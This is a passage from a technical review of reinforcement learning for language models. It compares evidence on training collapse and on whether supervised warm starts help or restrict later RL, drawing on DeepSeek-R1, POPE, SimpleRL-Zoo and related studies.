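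*Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that drops rollouts with failed tool calls, which kept gradients smaller and steadier. The researchers compared it with training on all the rollouts but ordering the problems from easy to hard, the remedy that the low-reward view would suggest. The ordering only partly reduced the instability. Easier problems should make early success more common, so this result suggests that scarce reward was not the only cause of the instability.

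### Correct answers that become less likely

Deng, Li and colleagues offer a rival account in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025). They trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5, each with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer questions with a search engine. With plain GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps. Instruction tuning did not prevent collapse, although it may not have covered this search task.

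Deng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a process they call lazy likelihood displacement. GRPO is supposed to raise the probability of correct rollouts, but in their runs that probability stayed flat and then fell, even while reward was rising.

This can happen because correct and incorrect rollouts are often similar. Suppose the model has to find where the director of a film was born. Two rollouts begin with almost the same sensible search for the director's name, but only one goes on to find the right birthplace. GRPO raises the probability of the search in the successful rollout and lowers it in the failed one. If the two searches were identical, these effects would roughly cancel out, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. Deng and colleagues show mathematically that the negative effect can outweigh the positive one when the model's internal representations of the two rollouts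 are similar and the failed rollout contains unlikely tokens, which produce larger gradients.

They found that both conditions became more common during training. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of incorrect rollouts retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct one. The probability of that first search also fell faster than that of the model's second action. Tool output worsened the problem, since the model assigned lower probability to its own responses with each additional round of searching.

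The crash developed in three stages. At first, the probability of correct rollouts hardly changed while reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, that probability fell slowly, though reward kept rising and gradients stayed normal. Then it dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed. To check that the updates themselves were responsible, Deng and colleagues took checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter instruct model from several points in training and applied a single GRPO update for one question at a time. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct rollouts less likely for more than half of the questions. They describe a spiral in which less likely rollouts produce larger harmful gradients, which make the rollouts even less likely.

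Their fix, called LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a good action less likely. It applies to rollouts with an advantage of zero or more, and it treats each search or answer as one action. If the action's total log-probability has fallen, the penalty is

sum over its tokens of max(0, old log-probability − new log-probability)

If one token's log-probability rises by 0.1 and two others fall by 0.3 and 0.1, the total falls, so the penalty is the sum of the two falls, 0.4. If one rises by 0.5 and another falls by 0.3, the total rises and there is no penalty. The model can therefore change its wording without penalty as long as the action as a whole does not become less likely.

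Without the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter instruct model collapsed at around step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, the average exact-match score of the 7-billion-parameter base model rose from 35.0% with plain GRPO to 48.0% with the penalty. The instruct version improved from 39.6% to 48.3%. The plain GRPO scores come from an earlier paper on the same set-up and are from the best checkpoint before the collapse, so the gains are not simply the result of comparing a working model with a collapsed one.

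The timing supports this account, because correct rollouts became less likely well before the gradients exploded. The share of valid searches and the response length also stayed nearly constant as entropy climbed, so malformed turns are unlikely to have started the decline. The penalty's success is weaker evidence for the exact mechanism, since penalizing falling probabilities also limits how far the model drifts in general.

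The two accounts overlap, since both involve unfamiliar tool output and failed rollouts that penalize good actions along with bad ones. Dropping rollouts with void turns would remove some of the negative updates that Deng and colleagues blame, so SimpleTIR's filter could work even if Deng and colleagues have the better explanation. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of search agents, presents void turns and a repetition trap as the two leading explanations of multi-turn crashes.

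### Repetitive rollouts and the choice of prompts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen2.5 instruct models on games and a simulated online shop. In a simple gambling game, the models at first reasoned in varied ways about which option would pay more. Later they repeated nearly the same phrases every time, and performance eventually collapsed. The researchers call this an "Echo Trap". RL rewards a pattern that works for a while, so the model produces more of it and the training data become less varied.

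In a PPO run on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the spread of rewards among rollouts from the same starting position dropped sharply at step 40. This was an early warning, since the average reward did not collapse until step 90, when the gradients also spiked. But a narrow spread is not harmful in itself, because the model was close to its best performance when the spread fell.

Wang and colleagues then trained only on the prompts with the widest spread of rewards, where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of prompts extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. The useful-group formula gives a reason to expect some gain, because prompts with mixed results carry the most signal, but it does not explain why PPO gained more than GRPO.

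Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, tested the repetition account on another model and found little support for it. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning mode on, to shop in the same simulated store. The run crashed, but they saw no sign in the spread of rewards that narrowing was the main problem. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not help, and neither did removing the KL penalty. Using more questions with fewer rollouts each only delayed the crash.

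The researchers had more success with PPO, which uses a second network called the critic. GRPO crashed in three of their five combinations of model and task, while PPO completed all five. A version of PPO that judged whole turns instead of single tokens scored higher than standard PPO in each case. They argue that GRPO fails because it gives every turn the same advantage and because its estimates are noisy when the environment is unpredictable. In the *RAGEN* runs, PPO usually lasted longer than GRPO but still collapsed on several tasks, which suggests that a critic doesn't always prevent collapse.

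Removing the KL penalty improved stability in *RAGEN*, made almost no difference in *Turn-PPO* and caused a crash in *Ring-Zero*. The models, tasks and training lengths all differed, so a developer cannot assume that a fix from one paper will work in another run. The procedure may also fail in more than one way. In tool calling, for instance, *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes collapse to RL over-amplifying control tokens.

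### Format rules and problem difficulty across ten base models

Most of these studies use one family of models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* tests more broadly whether direct RL can work when the procedure suits the model. It ran GRPO on ten base models, with about 8,000 mathematics problems for each and eight rollouts per problem. The reward depended only on the final answer. It kept most training settings the same but gave weaker models easier problems and simpler prompts.

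| Base model | Training problems | Average accuracy before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Easy | 5.3% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | 10.6% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | 11.3% | 29.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Hard | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | 12.1% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | 18.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 40.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | 37.2% | 59.5% |
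| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | 45.9% | 61.9% |

All ten models improved their average score across six mathematics benchmarks. Four of them were from outside the Qwen family, so direct RL does not depend on anything special in Qwen's pretraining text. But a higher score did not always mean better reasoning. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21.2% to 75.0%, yet many of its responses ran on into gibberish in several languages, and behaviours such as checking its work did not become more common.

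Two changes to the procedure were enough to make runs fail. The first was a strict format rule, which gave a reward of −1 to any response that did not put its final answer in a particular kind of box. Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the rule reliably at first, so it was penalized even for correct answers. Its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the rule from the start, but its performance still declined later in training.

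The second was problem difficulty. When Mistral-7B trained on the harder MATH problems, it rarely earned any reward, and again its responses grew longer with no gain in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, learned least from the easiest problems. The number of rollouts per problem also mattered. Mistral-Small-24B became unstable with one or four. After 100 steps, average accuracy was about six points higher with 32 rollouts than with eight.

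A strict format rule can also help. In *Ring-Zero*, a loose rule let the 104-billion-parameter model add endless garbled text after its answer, and its reward stopped improving. A stricter rule requiring the model to close its answer and then stop solved the problem. Whether a strict rule helps may depend on how often the model can follow it at the start of training. A rule the model can already follow discourages bad habits, but if the model usually breaks the rule, its correct answers go unrewarded.

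### Fine-tuning on short solutions first

*SimpleRL-Zoo* tested a little SFT as a possible remedy when base models struggle with instructions and formats. It fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, then ran the same RL as before. The fine-tuned models started with higher accuracy than the base model but ended with lower accuracy, and 500 steps of SFT did more harm than 100.

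They repeated the test with OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and responses, and measured the best average accuracy in the first 100 steps of RL. It was 49.6% with no SFT, 48.2% after 10 steps of SFT, 44.6% after 20, 38.9% after 200, and about 34% after 1,000 or more. At 512 examples per step, 20 steps is only about 10,000 examples. Accuracy fell much more on difficult problems. With 4,000 steps of SFT instead of none, it fell from 92.0% to 87.7% on GSM8K and from 45.0% to 21.6% on AMC 2023, a competition test.

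The fine-tuned models also used helpful reasoning behaviours less. Under direct RL, the share of responses in which Mistral-Small-24B checked its work or backtracked rose from almost zero to about 50%. This share peaked lower in the models first trained on short solutions, and in the model given 500 steps of SFT, checking declined later in the RL run.

These results count against the idea that a higher starting success rate is always better for RL, but they do not show that every warm start is harmful. The researchers tested only one model, and their RL stage was short; a longer run might have narrowed the gap. They also used ordinary short responses instead of the long reasoning that DeepSeek used, and Gandhi and colleagues found with Countdown that the content of demonstrations can matter a great deal.

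### The rescued models already earned some reward

A supporter of the low-reward view can reply that these fixes mostly rescued models that were already succeeding some of the time. None of them can produce a first success. Dropping void turns only removes bad rollouts, choosing the prompts with the most varied rewards requires some nonzero rewards, and LLDS only protects rollouts that are already correct.

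The starting scores support this view. Before SimpleTIR's training, Qwen2.5-7B with a Python tool could already solve some math problems. It solved only 1.7% of AIME 2024 but 18.0% of MATH500, and SimpleTIR's training data included MATH problems. At an 18% success rate, about 96% of groups of 16 rollouts would have mixed rewards. In *RAGEN*, the online shop was the task on which both PPO and GRPO avoided collapse, and the paper suggests that the task's high initial reward was part of the reason.

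Some of the procedural causes are also problems of scarce reward. Hard problems stopped Mistral-7B from learning because it almost never solved them, and the format rule hurt Llama because it counted correct answers as failures. Easier problems and a more lenient reward both raised the success rate. Even Tang, Cao and colleagues, whose trillion-parameter run is among the best evidence for direct RL, say that direct RL can only build on knowledge from pretraining. They also started with easily checked problems and moved to harder ones later.

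This reply explains why better procedures may not cure a stall, but it does not explain the crashes. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, correct rollouts began to lose probability while the models' reward was at its highest level so far. In *Turn-PPO*, Qwen3-1.7B crashed under GRPO with its reasoning mode on, but with the mode off it trained well and reached an average reward of 0.78.

Methods that help with scarce reward can also make training less stable. In *Ring-Zero*, variants of GRPO that gave more weight to unlikely tokens reduced the number of all-wrong groups faster, but they were also more prone to crash, and the variant that learned fastest was the least stable. A developer who starts from a weak base model therefore has more reason to use an aggressive method, and more need of safeguards such as the KL penalty.

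Demonstrations could help with crashes as well as stalls. If a warm start includes examples of tool use, the model learns to write sensible text after tool output, which makes tool output less unfamiliar when RL begins. That would block the first step in SimpleTIR's explanation of the crash. On this reading, the crash is a failure of the updates, but the lack of suitable demonstrations makes it more likely. Xue and colleagues accept that a warm start can make training more stable, but they prefer to avoid one because they think it restricts the strategies a model can discover.

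## The view that demonstrations limit what reinforcement learning can find

DeepSeek avoided a warm start for the same reason as Xue and colleagues, but at a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained R1-Zero without SFT because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit a model's exploration, and hoped that RL without them would lead to new ways of reasoning.

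According to this view, SFT makes a model imitate its demonstrator whether or not that helps solve the problem. People who write up a solution usually leave out their false starts and checks, and DeepSeek argues that such solutions often lack the explicit reflection and verification a model needs to learn. RL rewards only the result, so a model can settle on any method that works, including one that no person would write down. But if SFT makes a useful method rare enough, it may never appear in later rollouts, and RL can't strengthen it. A warm start could then raise the early reward but lower the final result.

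R1-Zero is the best evidence of what a model can find without a warm start. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek prompted it to give its reasoning and then an answer, and rewarded it only for correctness and format. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had not shown the model how to check its work. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked only after step 8,000. However, the pretraining text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have picked up some of its methods from them. The run shows that a large enough base model can do without a warm start, but not that a warm start would have done any harm.

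### DeepSeek's warm start, stage by stage

DeepSeek also trained the same base model with a warm start and tested it after each stage. Dev1 is the base model after SFT on a few thousand demonstrations, and Dev2 is Dev1 after RL on reasoning problems.

| Test | R1-Zero (direct RL) | Dev1 (warm start only) | Dev2 (warm start, then RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
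| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |

Dev1's SFT started from the base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME at the beginning of R1-Zero's training. A few thousand demonstrations raised that score to 59.0% without any RL. DeepSeek describes Dev1's reasoning as partly degraded compared with R1-Zero's and attributes this to the small number of demonstrations, but Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero, so the gap between them doesn't show that Dev1 lost any skill. Comparing R1-Zero with Dev2 is fairer, since both went through RL.

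That comparison gave mixed results. Dev2 scored 3.9 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME (about one problem out of 30), 5.1 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 14.2 points lower on CNMO. But it scored 13.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench, and the gain came mainly from medium and hard problems. R1-Zero solved 98% of the easy problems, 59% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Dev2 solved 100%, 82% and 30%. If the warm start had kept the model from finding unusual solutions in general, it should have done worse on the hard programming problems too.

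Even this comparison is not a clean ablation, because DeepSeek changed several things besides the warm start:

- **Length limit.** R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens per rollout until step 8,200 and up to 65,536 after that. Its accuracy jumped when the limit rose. Dev2 trained with the lower limit throughout.
- **Amount of training.** R1-Zero used about 101,000 GPU-hours. The whole training of DeepSeek-R1, of which Dev2 was an intermediate stage, used about 41,000.
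- **Reward.** Dev2 earned extra reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, where it left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

R1-Zero's lead in mathematics may partly come from its longer training and longer rollouts. The language reward is a less likely cause, if the result from the small model carries over to the large one.

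A further complication is that the demonstrations began as R1-Zero's own outputs. DeepSeek sampled several solutions per problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred examples that included reflection and verification, so the demonstrations contained the steps that it says human solutions leave out. The table therefore shows the effect of a small set of edited solutions from a model that had already learned by direct RL, and does not test DeepSeek's original hypothesis about human reasoning patterns. DeepSeek acknowledges that the unedited reasoning may have had potential beyond human ideas of how to reason.

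DeepSeek added the warm start mainly to improve the product. The company wanted readable output and reasoning that used "I", which users find more engaging. R1-Zero tended to use "we" or no pronoun. The warm start also made the model much better at ordinary requests. On ArenaHard, where another model compares responses to user prompts, the score rose from 53.6 for R1-Zero to 77.0 for Dev1.

Because of this editing, R1-Zero is a better model than R1 for studying what RL discovers. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, warn that R1's human-like reasoning may owe a lot to SFT and the selection of training data.

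### Smaller models that failed under direct RL

DeepSeek's first attempts at direct RL, described in its supplementary notes, used a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and did not reason any more accurately. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and it concludes that direct RL depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

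Size cannot be the only factor, because DeepSeek also had some success with another 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B. After about 10,000 updates of direct RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the developer's own instruct version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining text should not have included that kind of reasoning. The model specialises in mathematics, which may have given it enough early successes to learn from.

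For smaller models, demonstrations from a stronger model can be far more effective than exploration. DeepSeek ran direct RL on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps. It also fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 examples from the R1 project, with no RL afterwards.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RL | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
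| SFT on 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The demonstrations took this model well beyond what it had found by itself. DeepSeek infers that SFT on a stronger model's outputs is economical for small models, but that surpassing human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more RL. The worry about demonstrations therefore applies mainly to the most capable models, which have no better demonstrator to learn from. Demonstrations are less likely to limit a weaker model, since it was unlikely to find better methods by itself.

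### How fine-tuning could narrow the search

The usual explanation for the harm is that SFT concentrates probability on too few continuations. For each token in a demonstration, the loss is

SFT loss = −log(probability of the demonstrator's token)

The loss on demonstrations reaches zero only when the model gives each of the demonstrator's tokens a probability of 1. If the data contain several different solutions to a problem, the model minimises the loss by dividing its probability among them. With one solution per problem and many passes through the data, it can keep lowering the loss by memorising that solution. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other continuations become less likely, including correct ones.

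Suppose a hard problem has two plausible first steps. The obvious one never leads to the answer. The other does, and the model chooses it 5% of the time. With 16 rollouts, the chance that at least one tries the useful step is 56%. If SFT on ordinary solutions cuts the step's probability to 0.5%, that chance falls to 8%, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.20 to 0.03 nats. The same change makes the model more accurate on easier problems, where the obvious step works. Average accuracy can therefore rise even as RL becomes much less likely to learn to solve the hard problem.

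The arithmetic is the same as in the low-reward view, but in this view demonstrations may lower the success rate on problems that need an unusual approach even while they raise it on others. The loss would be more likely to show up in pass@k with a large k than in pass@1, which would mostly reflect the gain.

RL also narrows a model by itself, as the repetitive rollouts in *RAGEN* showed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, describes this as a feedback loop. Low entropy at the end of a warm-started run is therefore weak evidence that the warm start narrowed the model. Isolating the warm start's effect requires measuring entropy before RL begins and comparing it with that of a direct run.

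SFT does not always leave a model with less entropy than it had before. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 46,000 mathematics problems, with three passes through the data. They report that entropy fell rapidly during SFT and argue that this leaves RL with less to explore, but their results give an entropy of 0.15 for the base model and 0.31 after ordinary SFT. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 21.2% to 48.5%. One possible reason for the higher entropy is that long reasoning has more points where the text could continue in different ways than the base model's usual solutions do.

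Higher entropy is not always useful either. When Wang and colleagues added a term to the SFT loss that rewarded entropy, entropy rose to 0.36 but average accuracy fell to 48.1%. The term spreads probability over all tokens, so the model's output varies more in its facts and numbers as well as in its approach to a problem.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports similar results for agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Some models learned from the demonstrator's commands alone, and others also learned to predict the computer's responses. Learning both together gave higher entropy before RL, and entropy was still higher after GRPO, at 0.779 compared with 0.716 for commands alone. A model that learned the responses first and the commands afterwards began RL with similarly high entropy, but ended with the lowest entropy of all the models trained with standard GRPO. The model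 with the highest entropy was trained with a different RL method, ECHO, and solved fewer tasks than its GRPO counterpart. In these experiments, entropy at the start of RL did not reliably predict entropy at the end, and higher entropy did not always mean more tasks solved.

### Using solutions as hints instead of targets

If imitation causes the harm, as the narrowing account holds, a model should do better when it can use a solution without learning to reproduce it. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on hard mathematics problems. The experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruct model, so it tests the effect of adding more demonstrations.

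They chose problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens for each. Their method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), works in four steps:

1. Take a correct solution to the problem, such as one written by a person.
2. Find the shortest opening section from which the model can reach the right answer at least once. If no section works, use a random one that is less than a quarter of the solution.
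3. Put this section in the prompt and tell the model to study it and continue from there.
4. Run GRPO on an equal mixture of problems with and without the hint.

The hint makes a first success more likely, but the model trains only on what it writes itself, not on the words of the hint.

Qu and colleagues compared POPE with plain RL and with two kinds of warm start. One used complete human solutions. The other used the same opening sections as POPE, each followed by a correct continuation generated by the model. The first two result columns are for the hard training problems, and the last two are for AIME 2025 and the harder HMMT 2025.

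| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| RL alone | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| SFT on full solutions, then RL | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| SFT on openings and own continuations, then RL | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |

Both warm starts did worse than RL alone on every measure in the table. On AIME, they left the model less accurate than before any training. POPE did best throughout, though all the methods drew on the same problems and POPE used the same opening sections as the second warm start. The useful information was available in each case, but the methods differed in whether the model had to imitate it.

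The entropy measurements fit the narrowing account. When RL followed SFT on openings and continuations, entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the model could solve fewer of the hard problems than with POPE. Qu and colleagues explain that nearly identical openings dominated the updates, while the rare correct solutions were among continuations the model no longer tried.

Stopping SFT earlier did not solve the problem. After many passes over the human solutions, the model had memorised them and its entropy was too low. After fewer passes, its entropy was high, but it could not reliably write in either its old style or the style of the solutions. In a separate test with no warm start, rewarding entropy during RL made it grow out of control without making more problems solvable. Raising the clipping limit to allow larger updates towards rare successes had much the same effect.

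It is less obvious why practice with hints helps when the hints are removed. Qu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model often goes back over the steps in the hint, and so learns to succeed from points it could also reach without one. To check this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint. The model then solved more problems with hints but did worse without them, as their explanation predicts.

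POPE's results also qualify Prakash and Buvanesh's finding that adding easier versions of the same puzzle ended a stall. When Qu and colleagues added 256 easier mathematics problems to their hard ones, pass@1 on the hard problems fell from 13.6% to 8.2%. With about 1,000 easier problems it fell to 2.2%, while POPE still reached 14.0% with the same mixture. In a small test that paired one hard problem with one easy one, a closely related easy problem helped slightly and an unrelated one slowed learning. Easier problems seem to help when the model learns something from them that the hard ones require. Otherwise the updates mostly improve performance on problems the model can already solve.

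POPE is the strongest evidence that imitation can restrict later RL, but its SFT data covered a narrow range because the hard set contained only 256 problems. Human solutions also differ a great deal from the model's usual reasoning. The method requires the model to follow an instruction and build on someone else's partial solution. Models normally learn instruction-following from demonstrations, so a raw base model might not be able to use the hints.

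### Poor reasoning traces in a video model

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for video question answering in *VideoAuto-R1*. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. For the warm start, they used Video-R1-CoT, an existing collection of questions with written reasoning and answers. For RL, they used GRPO on about 83,000 text, image and video problems and prompted the model to reason before answering.

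| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 67.1% | 54.7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 60.1% | 64.0% | 53.8% |
| RL with no warm start | 66.1% | 71.2% | 56.4% |
| SFT on reasoning, then RL | 61.7% | 64.3% | 53.5% |

SFT lowered all three scores, and the RL that followed recovered little of the loss, so the final model was worse than the original on every test. RL without SFT matched or improved on the original. Liu and colleagues blame the quality of the demonstrations. They argue that a modern instruct model already knows how to write out its reasoning, so SFT adds little, and poor examples distort what the model does well.

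This explanation is plausible, but the ablation does not test it, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat the warm start with better reasoning. They also did not report entropy for these runs, so it is unclear whether SFT narrowed the model's search. SFT may instead have taught the model to reason badly about videos, leaving more for RL to correct.

Skipping SFT may have had its own drawback. The final VideoAuto-R1 system gives an answer, reasons about it, and then answers again. When the task was to find the moment at which an event occurs, the second answer scored exactly the same as the first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the task may need little reasoning, or that the model may never have learned to reason about it because it had no demonstrations.

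### The fault may lie in the demonstrations or the way of training on them

Defenders of the warm start can accept all these results but blame them on poor examples, too few examples, or too many passes over the same ones, rather than on demonstrations in general. SimpleRL-Zoo's harmful warm start, for instance, used short solutions, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' examples of backtracking helped Llama learn much more from RL.

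VideoAuto-R1 offers some support for this reply. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model to answer directly, without written reasoning, on the data they used for RL. This raised VideoMME from 66.0% to 67.0% and VideoMMMU from 54.7% to 56.5%. The damage therefore came with that particular collection of reasoning, not from SFT itself. Liu and colleagues did not report results for RL after the answer-only fine-tuning.

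The training method matters as well as the choice of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues designed CurioSFT, a form of SFT that lets a model learn from demonstrations while still giving some probability to alternatives. Besides the usual loss, it pulls the model towards a flatter version of its own predictions, which keeps the tokens in the same order but narrows the gaps between their probabilities. The pull is strongest where the model is already unsure, such as at a word that could begin a new line of reasoning, and weak where it is confident, such as in the middle of a calculation.

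Before RL, CurioSFT averaged 51.0% on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.5% for ordinary SFT on the same demonstrations, and its entropy was 0.43 rather than 0.31. In the RL stage, Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.0 points. Part of that gain may come from the better starting point, but the gain is larger than CurioSFT's 2.5-point lead before RL. So the way a developer carries out a warm start can affect how much RL improves the model afterwards.

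POPE's second warm start is harder to explain this way. The model wrote the continuations itself, and all of them led to correct answers, so neither an unfamiliar style nor bad reasoning seems enough to explain the harm. The small number of problems may be a cause, since a model memorises solutions most easily when it trains repeatedly on only a few. A larger and more varied set might have done less harm, but Qu and colleagues did not test one.

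To make the next version, Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a much larger set of about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning solutions, which DeepSeek produced by sampling from Dev2 and keeping the correct answers. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME 2024 with no further RL. That matched R1-Zero and was 4.1 points above Dev2, so the demonstrator's average accuracy did not cap the model's.

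Even with the larger set, Dev3 scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO (77.3% against 88.1%) and GPQA Diamond (71.2% against 75.8%). A last round of RL produced the released DeepSeek-R1 and raised those scores only to 78.8% and 71.5%. That round lasted 1,700 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and its last 400 steps also trained the model on general requests. The remaining gap could come from the demonstrations, the shorter training or the added training on general requests.

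## Reasoning: whether a warm start changes the final result or only the beginning

Suppose two copies of a base model train on the same mathematics problems, and only one gets a warm start. If scarce reward is the main obstacle, the warm-started copy should score higher early on, because more of its groups contain a success. The other copy should eventually catch up if it earns some reward, but not improve if it earns none. If the training procedure is at fault, the final result depends on the settings. With unstable settings, the copy without demonstrations may collapse, while with stable ones both copies should reach a similar score. If demonstrations narrow the search, the warm-started copy should start higher and finish lower than the other, and more SFT should reduce its final score further.

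Researchers measure the final result when they stop training, which in experiments on this question is often after 400 to 1,000 steps of RL. R1-Zero trained for 10,400. A warm start that only saves time can therefore look like a permanent gain, because the model trained without one may not have had time to catch up.

### A crash that happened twice

*InftyThink+* provides some of the most direct evidence for a warm start in reasoning. In this method, the model reasons in rounds and ends each one with a summary of its progress. In the next round, it sees only the problem and that summary. The warm start teaches this format with three passes through OpenThoughts-114K, a collection of reasoning solutions. The researchers cut these solutions into segments and added summaries written by another model. For the ablation, they removed the warm start and kept the RL settings, reward and computing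 set-up the same.

Without the warm start, performance improved early and then crashed as described earlier, with a spike in the loss and a surge in entropy near the end. A second run with identical settings showed the same pattern. The repeat strengthens the evidence, but if direct RL crashed only half the time, two runs would still both crash a quarter of the time.

The researchers do not name the checkpoint from which these runs started, calling it only "the vanilla model". Their main experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If the ablation also used that model, even the run "without cold start" effectively began with a large warm start, and the experiment tested only the effect of adding another. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no post-training. Their argument for the warm start is about purely pretrained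 models, which suggests that the ablation used Qwen3-4B-Base, but most of their other ablations use the distilled model.

It is also unclear which format the runs used. The researchers argue that a model without a warm start cannot reliably write usable summaries, which makes its reward sparse and noisy. However, they label the runs "vanilla RL" in their captions, and elsewhere they use "vanilla" for ordinary reasoning in one long response, which needs no summaries. Trouble with summaries would also more likely cause a poor start than a good start followed by a crash.

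The late timing fits the procedural view better. The numerical fault that crashed some of the *Ring-Zero* runs is a less likely cause here, because training in *InftyThink+* ignored tokens on which the two programs disagreed too much. But *InftyThink+* does not report a test of a lower learning rate or tighter clipping in the run without a warm start. The warm start kept this procedure stable, but a different procedure might have been stable without one.

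### How rising and falling entropy can both end learning

According to the narrowing account, falling entropy causes the collapse, but entropy rose in the *InftyThink+* crash. Falling or rising entropy can end learning because either can leave GRPO with groups in which every rollout earns the same reward.

When entropy is very low, the model tends to solve a given problem on every attempt or on none, though its average success rate may not change. A model that solves each problem 20% of the time gets mixed rewards in 83% of its groups of eight attempts. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest has the same average, but none of its groups have mixed rewards.

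When entropy is very high, the model often picks unlikely tokens, and a long solution gives it many chances to go wrong. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and any bad token ruins it. If each token has a 0.01% chance of being bad, about 90% of solutions survive. If the chance rises to 1%, only about 0.004% survive, and nearly every group has only zero rewards. Real models can recover from some slips, so their success rate would fall less sharply.

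In the logs, the low-entropy failure should appear as shrinking updates. With high entropy, unlikely tokens can produce very large gradients before the reward disappears, which would fit the loss spike in *InftyThink+*. A warm start could protect a model from the high-entropy failure by keeping its output orderly, while making the low-entropy failure more likely. Falling entropy is not always a warning sign, though, because when the researchers repeated their full method three times, entropy fell in every run while reward rose steadily.

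### How much reinforcement learning adds after a warm start

If a warm start affects only the beginning of training, RL alone should reach about the same score as SFT followed by RL. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) tested this on problems that combine text and images, such as geometry and charts. The researchers used about 50,000 problems for both stages and took the demonstrations from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model in the same family as the ones they trained. The scores are averages over four visual mathematics benchmarks.

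| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.00 | 49.47 |
| SFT alone | 49.46 | 53.62 |
| RL alone | 48.79 | 55.10 |
| SFT, then RL | 50.84 | 55.66 |

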